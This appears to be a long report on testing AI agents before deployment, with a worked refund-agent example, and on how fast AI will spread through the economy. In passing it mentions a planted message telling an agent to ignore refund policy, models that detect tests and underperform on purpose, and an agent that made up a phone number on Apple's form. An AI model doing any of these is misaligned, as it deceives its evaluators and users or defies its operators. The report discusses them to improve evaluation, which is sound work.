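Firms can do this only if developers publish scores by category, as Gans asks them to. For a firm that doesn't know its own mix of tasks, Gans suggests treating a wide spread between categories as a warning. But the retailer's partial refunds may be harder than the benchmark's, and reweighting can't correct for that. The scores are therefore most useful for deciding which models to test. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* recommends the same use in medicine, where some systems with modest benchmark scores have helped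 patients and others with high scores have failed.

### Testing on past requests

The retailer first has to define failure, and the definition should cover the agent's methods as well as its results. An agent that pays the right amount after opening another customer's account has failed. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software. The retailer might let it send money only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to $200.

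Next, the retailer assigns a dollar cost to each kind of error. Suppose refusing or delaying a valid refund costs $30 in repeat calls and lost business, paying the wrong amount costs $40, and giving one customer's money or details to another costs $2,000.

Someone outside the project then draws 600 past requests at random, so that nobody can pick easy ones. The sample should cover a full year, because requests after Christmas may differ from those in June. Experienced staff decide the right outcome for each request, since some of the original decisions will have been wrong. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), errors in an answer key distort measures of reliability even more than measures of accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

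The agent handles each request five times in a copy of the retailer's system, including runs with reworded messages and faulty tools. The repeats measure how consistent the agent is, but 600 requests run five times are not 3,000 independent tests, because an agent that fails a request once will probably fail it again.

A random sample contains few of the most dangerous situations, so the retailer should also create some as tests. For example, two customers might share a name, or a message might instruct the agent to ignore the refund policy. The payment service might also time out just after paying, so an agent that tries again would pay twice. Engineers call this accelerated testing. The retailer should report these results separately, because including them would make the ordinary error rate look far too high.

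### Two pass marks

Suppose the agent makes no serious errors but gets 3% of the random sample wrong, half through refusals and half through wrong amounts. Its ordinary mistakes cost an average of $1.05 per request (1.5% of $30 plus 1.5% of $40), and running it costs another $0.30. Staff cost $4 per request, and their mistakes add $0.50.

The retailer also times its staff as they check the agent's decisions, with some planted errors among them. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors of every kind, and that staff redo the requests they catch. If r is the unknown rate of serious errors, the average costs per request are:

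- staff alone: $4.50
- agent with every decision checked: $0.30 + $1.00 + $0.10 for redone work + $0.21 for missed ordinary errors + $400r for missed serious ones, or $1.61 + $400r
- agent without checks: $1.35 + $2,000r

The checked agent is cheaper than staff if fewer than 0.72% of requests lead to a serious error. Dropping the checks saves money only if the rate is below 0.016%, or about one request in 6,000. The retailer therefore needs one pass mark for deploying the agent with checks and a much stricter one for removing them. It should set both before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to loosen them.

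### How many clean runs does it take?

The agent made no serious errors in 600 requests, but its true rate of serious errors may not be zero. If that rate is r and requests are independent, the chance of n requests without a serious error is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. For 600 requests the limit is 0.5%, which meets the first pass mark. Meeting the second would take nearly 19,000 requests without a serious error. Showing that any system is 99.9% reliable at the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

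A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that makes a serious error once in 5,000 requests, a fifth of the rate a 99.9% standard allows, has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 requests without one. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would then need about 4,700 requests in total to show 99.9%. The retailer should fix the length of the test in advance, because extending a failed test gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

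*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes killed Americans at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

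Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone could not establish safety before release, and called for other kinds of tests and for rules that adapt as evidence comes in. Waymo's cars did not approach 275 million miles until 2026, six years after the company opened its service to the public.

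Targeted tests can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose the agent could confuse two customers only when they share a name or address, which happens in 2% of requests. If it handles 500 such requests without a serious error, the plausible error rate is at most 0.6% among them and 0.012% across all requests. That would meet the second pass mark, while a random sample would need 25,000 requests to establish the same limit. But this works only if the evaluators know where serious errors can occur. If the agent also confuses customers who reply to an old email thread, the 0.012% limit no longer holds. Limiting refunds to the original card is a safer precaution because it prevents misdirected payments whatever the cause.

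### Trial and release

The retailer now gives the agent a random 10% of live requests, with staff checking every decision, and leaves the rest to staff. The split is random because if employees chose which requests to pass on, the agent might do well only because it got the easy ones. The retailer compares the two groups on cost per request, the share of customers who get in touch again within a month, and disputed payments, some of which will arrive weeks later. A live trial can also reveal problems that a test on past requests can't, since customers may discover that the agent accepts a certain excuse and start using it.

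Starting small limits the damage if the test was misleading. At a serious error rate of 0.5%, the highest rate still plausible after the first test, the agent would make about ten serious errors in the first month, and staff would catch eight of them. If the retailer had given the agent all 20,000 requests without checks, about 100 serious errors would have gone uncaught.

If the first month goes well, the retailer can raise the agent's share to half. After two more months, the agent will have handled 22,000 requests, enough to meet the second pass mark if neither staff nor customers have found a serious error. The retailer can then stop checking most decisions but should still check a random sample, because customers and products change.

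A change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate the earlier test results, so Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever the change affects. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini making a similar point about the RAND calculation, which assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes. If a supplier replaced its model every two months, the retailer could never finish counting. The retailer can ask to keep a fixed version, or it can rerun the 600 requests and the dangerous cases on each new version and return to full checking until it has the results.

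### Near misses and incident reports

Near misses give earlier warning because they are more common than serious errors. The refund agent's near misses include a payment that the $200 limit blocked and an attempt to open the wrong account. A rise from two to six near misses per 1,000 requests after an update would justify a pause even if no customer had lost money.

Pan and colleagues show why such events have to be measured as rates, using California's records of disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves self-driving mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224, the most of the four companies they studied, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove so much further that its rate was the lowest, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with Zoox's 0.593. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's showed no clear improvement. Disengagements are an imperfect warning because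 they miss any danger that the safety driver didn't notice, and the retailer's near misses have the same weakness.

Reports from other firms can reveal kinds of failure that one retailer might not see for years. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where pilots and others can report problems anonymously in a standard format. Without a measure of total use, such as mileage for cars, these reports are better for finding causes than for estimating failure rates. Nobody has settled how to do any of this for agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found repeated calls for guidance on both field studies and incident monitoring.

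### Thresholds, open-world tests and randomised trials

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to production, with higher minimums for agents that do more without supervision. They don't say what the minimums should be, but the retailer's pass marks show one way to derive them from costs. Official guidance offers little help so far. A best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, defers to other publications on agent reliability, including Rabanser and colleagues' paper.

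Thresholds are easy to apply and repeat, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. Secret test data makes that harder. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. The retailer's own requests are already secret, but a manager whose bonus depends on the launch could still choose easy ones for the test.

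*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes giving an agent one long task in the real world and studying closely what it does. In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it lost track of a password it already had.

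The researchers also found details in the agent's logs that a pass mark would not have shown. The agent made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form, and the app's sound switch did nothing. The test cost roughly $1,000, of which only $25 was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was for checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted.

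A test that records one success can't show how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues say that such tests also can't rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They recommend that testers who can afford it report the success rate over many attempts, or per dollar.

A randomised trial of workers with and without AI is the only one of the three that measures what the tool adds to people's work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials. It warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway, that the model's developer may update it halfway through, and that the results may not apply to other users or models. METR's second trial with software developers had another problem, because participants held back the tasks they least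 wanted to do without AI.

| | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability thresholds | Low on public benchmarks, high on a firm's own tasks | Low | High | High if the tasks are public |
| Open-world tests | High, but for one task | About $1,000 for the App Store test, plus experts' time | Low | Hard to train for, but testers can pick a flattering task or help too much |
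| Randomised trials of workers | High if people do their usual work | High, and often months of waiting | Moderate until the model changes | Low for developers, but participants can avoid some tasks |

The best combination for the retailer is to set thresholds for an agent's performance on its own secret requests, then run a randomised field trial. An open-world test would be a poor basis for handing agents 20,000 refunds a month, but it is a good way to discover what agents may soon do at scale. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it because anyone could use the same method to flood the App Store with apps.

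### Best attempts and typical attempts

For deliberate misuse, tests of dangerous abilities should still measure the best result that a determined person could get, because an attacker can try many times. A model that breaks into a company's network on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which calls for extra training, better tools and teams of agents, with resources to match those of the attackers the developer has in mind.

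If such a test finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers searched. Suppose they think it equally likely that a model has a dangerous ability or lacks it. If their methods would reveal the ability 60% of the time when it is present, and never suggest it when it is absent, a failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. If the methods would reveal it 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends measuring this detection rate on another model known to have the ability. The estimate will be too high if the model under test detects the test and underperforms.

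Evaluations should report both an agent's best result from many attempts and how reliably it succeeds. Peak ability isn't enough to judge every danger, because an attacker whose first mistake would alert the defenders also needs a reliable agent. The best of many attempts can also show ordinary firms what agents may do dependably in a year or two.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates what a model can do from what it does reliably by asking each question in several wordings. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, 30 in half the wordings and 10 in none. Its average is 75%, but it can answer 90% of the questions in at least one wording and only 60% in all of them. The 90% is the relevant figure for judging dangerous abilities, while a retailer deploying the model needs to know the 60%. *SO-Arena* (2026) also reports two scores, one for capability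 and one for whether a model keeps its choice when the options are reordered and recognises when none of them is right.

### What to publish with each model

Six kinds of figure would give a firm most of what it needs to compare models before testing one itself.

| Figure | What a firm can do with it |
|---|---|
| Success rate in each category of task, with the number of tasks | Reweight the scores for its own work |
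| Share of tasks solved at least once in ten runs, and in all ten | Compare peak ability with consistency |
| Fall in the success rate when testers reword requests or make tools fail | Judge how well the results will hold up in ordinary use |
| Serious errors per 1,000 tasks, with the 95% upper limit | Decide whether the agent could ever work without checks |
| Error rate on the half of tasks where the agent is most confident | Decide whether staff can check only the other half |
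| Cost of an attempt, and the time a person needs to check it | Compare the agent with its staff |

Developers should also report the model version, the scaffold and how they define a serious error, because the figures mean little without them. Ten runs are far too few to test for dangerous abilities, which need a separate search with a much larger budget.

Researchers could test whether these figures predict adoption, which is still an open question. They would record the figures when a model comes out, forecast how much work firms will give it in each category over the next year, and compare the forecasts with actual use. They should measure use in hours or tasks, not by the number of firms with a subscription. The figures are worth publishing for this purpose only if forecasts that include them are more accurate than forecasts based on average success rates and prices alone.

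The most informative comparison would be between two models with similar prices and average scores but different consistency. If consistency affects deployment, firms should prefer the more consistent model for work that nobody checks, and care less about the difference where staff review everything. If firms choose the same way for both kinds of work, consistency is probably not what limits deployment. Firms might also use a model more because it came bundled with software they already had, so researchers would need to compare firms with a similar choice of suppliers. Few leading models come out in a year, so most of the evidence would have to come from comparing how firms use the same model for different categories of work.

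## Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

People who agree that AI is improving quickly can disagree by decades about when it will change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take about as long to spread as electricity or computers did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI able to do all office work may well exist before 2028. Software development is the best test of both views so far, because AI agents have spread faster there than in any other large field.

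### The case for decades

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will take "decades, not years". They expect the steps after invention to take most of the time, so their argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down.

Part of the delay comes from tacit knowledge, the things people in an organisation know but have never written down. Epoch AI illustrates this with email. A model can answer a message about a job in seconds, but it lacks context such as whether the recipient wants the job or what was said in earlier conversations. Supplying that context might mean recording what people say all day, which would raise privacy problems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, would then have to find out for itself what works.

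Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a product's availability is a poor measure of its use. A supplier can release a tool to everyone overnight, but people need time to change their habits and learn its risks. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But this comparison doesn't account for the high price of computers or the hours people spent using each technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption may have been slower than PC adoption.

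Safety is the third limit. The two researchers compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and none used the methods behind modern AI. They conclude that adoption lags decades behind innovation in such areas. That may overstate the delay, because newer methods might predict these outcomes hardly any better, which would leave little reason to switch.

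Kapoor and colleagues restated the position in November 2026, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it spreads. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They don't treat the length of trials as fixed, and want to know whether regulators and researchers can shorten them safely. The forecast of slow diffusion therefore depends partly on how institutions behave, and could be wrong if they reform.

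### The case for years

AI needs much less new equipment than electrification did. Most office workers already have a computer that can run a chatbot or an agent over the internet, and a supplier can give all its customers a better model on the same day. Users therefore don't have to wait for new buildings and machines, though having access to AI doesn't ensure that they use it well.

AI can also help make the changes a firm needs in order to use it. An agent can write the software that connects it to the firm's records, draft new procedures and produce training material, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory around it. If a tool costs $50,000 and the changes around it cost $500,000, agents that did 60% of the work on those changes at almost no cost would cut the total from $550,000 to about $250,000.

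Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that AI might eventually adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs around them. A new employee gets a laptop and some passwords, then learns by reading old files, asking colleagues questions and gradually picking up the unwritten rules, without the firm having to redesign its departments. An agent that could do the same would need little complementary investment, and the firm could also copy it. Second Thoughts cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's idea that Google might one day make a million copies of the AI equivalents of its star engineers, including their tacit knowledge.

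AI could also spread without every firm adopting it willingly, because start-ups, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take customers from cautious competitors. Second Thoughts grants that history favours the view that AI will spread slowly. It argues that this view depends on a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on society choosing to keep people in control of what AI does.

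The AI Futures Project thinks such general AI is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

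Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If AI is already speeding up the research that improves it, extrapolating from earlier years will underestimate future progress.

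However, the forecasts have been unstable. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Because one estimate differed so much from the model's forecast, its later forecasts could also prove too fast or too slow.

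The forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without selling it to anyone or getting a hospital's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the steps that have to happen outside the laboratory, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would refute it only by speeding up those steps too.

### Why programmers adopted agents first

Coding agents became a distinct kind of product in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of them in the public histories of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Within months, an estimated 22% to 29% of projects had adopted coding agents, including projects run by established organisations. That is a high rate for such a new tool, though it doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

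Several features of programming make this possible. Automated tests let programmers check code with little effort. Programmers also keep every earlier version of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change. Many teams already required a colleague to review each change before it was merged, so they didn't have to invent a new check for AI.

Programmers can also build their own tools. If an agent keeps breaking a project's conventions, a programmer can write down the rules in a file that the agent reads, or write a script that catches the mistakes. A nurse who dislikes how an agent handles patient records probably has to wait for the hospital's software supplier to change it.

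*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) examined such files in 441 projects. Agents increased commits (saved changes) by 28% to 38%, whether or not a project had the files. But among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them. Programmers wrote almost three quarters of the files once and never changed them. A useful complement to AI can therefore take very little work, though disciplined teams are probably more likely to write such files and might have produced tidier code anyway.

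### Two large rewrites

Software companies used to avoid rewriting a large program in another language, because customers could wait a year or more for a product that did much the same as before. In 2026, Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and GitHub's Copilot agent were both rewritten in Rust. Gergely describes the Bun rewrite in detail in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and Toub (2026) describes the Copilot rewrite in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*.

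| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | One engineer, running 64 agents | Mainly one engineer, with a team around the project |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

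Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing the program. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a translation guide, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Within two minutes of starting the full run, the agents began to undo one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. They then translated everything in about two days, while other agents reviewed each change.

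The result had about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling. The agents fixed these mostly overnight, then took several more days to get the new version through Bun's tests. Those tests made the project possible. According to Willison (2026), they contain a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could hold the new version to the same standard as the old one.

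The Rust rewrite of Bun reached users quickly, through one product whose owner could watch for faults. Anthropic began running the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, on June 17. Willison reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Although the code was finished, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found no new public release by July 27, eleven weeks after the previous one, and 2,475 automated code changes still waiting for a decision.

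GitHub took longer but changed a working product in stages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's engineers merged the new code through 128 changes, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Toub, quoted by Downie (2026) in *Making the migration affordable*, says more carefully that a single developer did most of the migration while the rest of the team continued to expand the product.

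These cases are impressive, but they come from companies with an interest in the result. GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic had owned Bun since December 2025. A rewrite is also unusually well suited to agents because the old program defines what the new one should do. Gergely thinks others could repeat Bun's success if they have an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests, and are willing to spend money without knowing the outcome. Much business software lacks such thorough tests, and work on a new product has no old version to copy.

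Sumner says the realistic alternative was to do nothing and keep fixing bugs. In such cases, agents mainly make a project worth doing for the first time, rather than replace a team. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of software. If so, estimates of AI's value based only on time saved in existing work will be too low.

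### More code, but how much more software?

In ordinary firms, agents have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used an analytics company's records to compare firms that adopted coding tools at different times. In the August version, which covers 718 firms up to March 2026, agents raised lines of code by 30%. Resolved issues, meaning pieces of work that had gone into use, didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out a gain above 12%.

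Newer data soften that result. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the November version includes data through August 2026 and covers 655 firms. Code rose by 44%, and resolved issues rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton consider borderline evidence of an increase. Changes took 56% longer to get approved. Firms moved staff from writing code to reviewing it, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

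Review is hard to expand because it needs people who know the code. In 83% of cases, the reviewer was already familiar with it. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff describes it, projects that if review doesn't get faster, software output will rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding, the projected rise is 341%. A five-year projection from this kind of model is only a rough guide, but the difference between the two figures shows how much projected output depends on the speed of review.

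One company dealt with the bottleneck by automating much of its code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI and reached that target in ten months. Developers merged about 12% more changes when they started using AI, rising to 1.5 times their earlier output as they gained experience. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

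The share of changes that the firm had to reverse or repair didn't rise. Either automatic review worked, or the damage takes longer to appear. Developers also chose how much to use AI, so some of the gain may come from developers who were keen or already improving. Still, the case fits parts of both theories. People had to learn, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they did so in months rather than decades.

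### Revenue as evidence of demand

Revenue is stronger evidence of demand than survey answers. In November 2026, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 144% from the first to the second. The slower rate, if sustained, would still nearly quintuple revenue in a year.

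Customers who pay that much presumably expect something useful and are unlikely to be buying only for occasional use. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, since a firm pays for coding agents even if nobody merges the code they write. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so present prices may not cover the full cost of the service. And $17 billion a quarter is only about 0.2% of American GDP, so rapid growth is compatible with a small effect on the economy so far.

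Growth at one company can also come partly at a rival's expense. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than it had projected. Revenue for the whole industry would be a better measure of diffusion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) use revenue to help forecast automated coding, but they prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

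### Models that customers can't use

Customers sometimes can't get the AI model they want, whereas discussions of slow diffusion before 2026 mostly concerned customers who had access to a technology but didn't use it much. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A firm that relied on a withdrawn Anthropic model would have lost access to it for almost three weeks, which gives other firms a reason to keep a second supplier or avoid depending on the newest model.

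AI developers also hold back their own models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long. Delays could be much longer if developers can't fix such problems. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026), both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

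A model can do a lot of work before the public has access to it. Bun (2026) disclosed that Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the Bun rewrite. That was real deployment, because the code went into a product that customers use, but public data on AI adoption would barely show it. The Census Bureau's survey would count Anthropic as one more business that uses AI, and household surveys reach very few employees of AI companies. The rewrite also didn't add $165,000 to Anthropic's revenue, since the company was using its own model.

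Developers' internal use of unreleased models has little effect on estimates of how many people use AI, because the leading developers employ a tiny share of the workforce. It has a larger effect on measurements of the gap between capability and deployment. If a model speeds up a developer's research for six months before its release, adoption data will show its economic use starting six months too late. And if a developer publishes test results for a model it has withheld, the model's lack of customers isn't evidence that firms were slow to adopt it or that it was unreliable.

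### Where the two sides differ

Kapoor and colleagues also expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores can no longer settle the argument. The remaining disagreement is about what happens once a capable model exists.

| Point in dispute | Would favour slow diffusion | Would favour fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge? | Firms need as much time and staff to set up new models as old ones | Set-up gets much quicker with each model |
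| Can checking keep up? | Approval queues grow and finished work rises slowly | Finished work rises almost as fast as code, with no more faults |
| Must cautious firms follow early adopters? | Market shares hardly change | Firms built around AI take customers from established ones |
| Is software a special case? | Heavy use stays concentrated in programming | Fields with few automatic checks follow within a few years |
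| Do institutions adapt? | Approvals and trials take as long as before | Regulators shorten them without more harm |

Hours of use can help put dates on the disagreement. AI assisted 5.3% of American work hours in August 2026. Suppose that share follows a logistic curve and eventually reaches 100%. If it takes the usual 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, it would reach 50% between about 2036 and 2046. To reach 50% by the end of 2030, AI would have to spread more than twice as fast as the 15-year pace.

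By August 2028, AI would assist about 7% to 9% of work hours on the slow paths and about 17% on the fast one. The survey could distinguish between these because its results vary by only about a percentage point from quarter to quarter. The paths generously assume that AI will eventually assist all work, and a lower ceiling would change the dates. Counting workers' hours would also leave out agents that run with nobody involved, which is the form the fastest diffusion would take. Researchers would therefore need to track firms' finished output as well as staff hours spent with AI.
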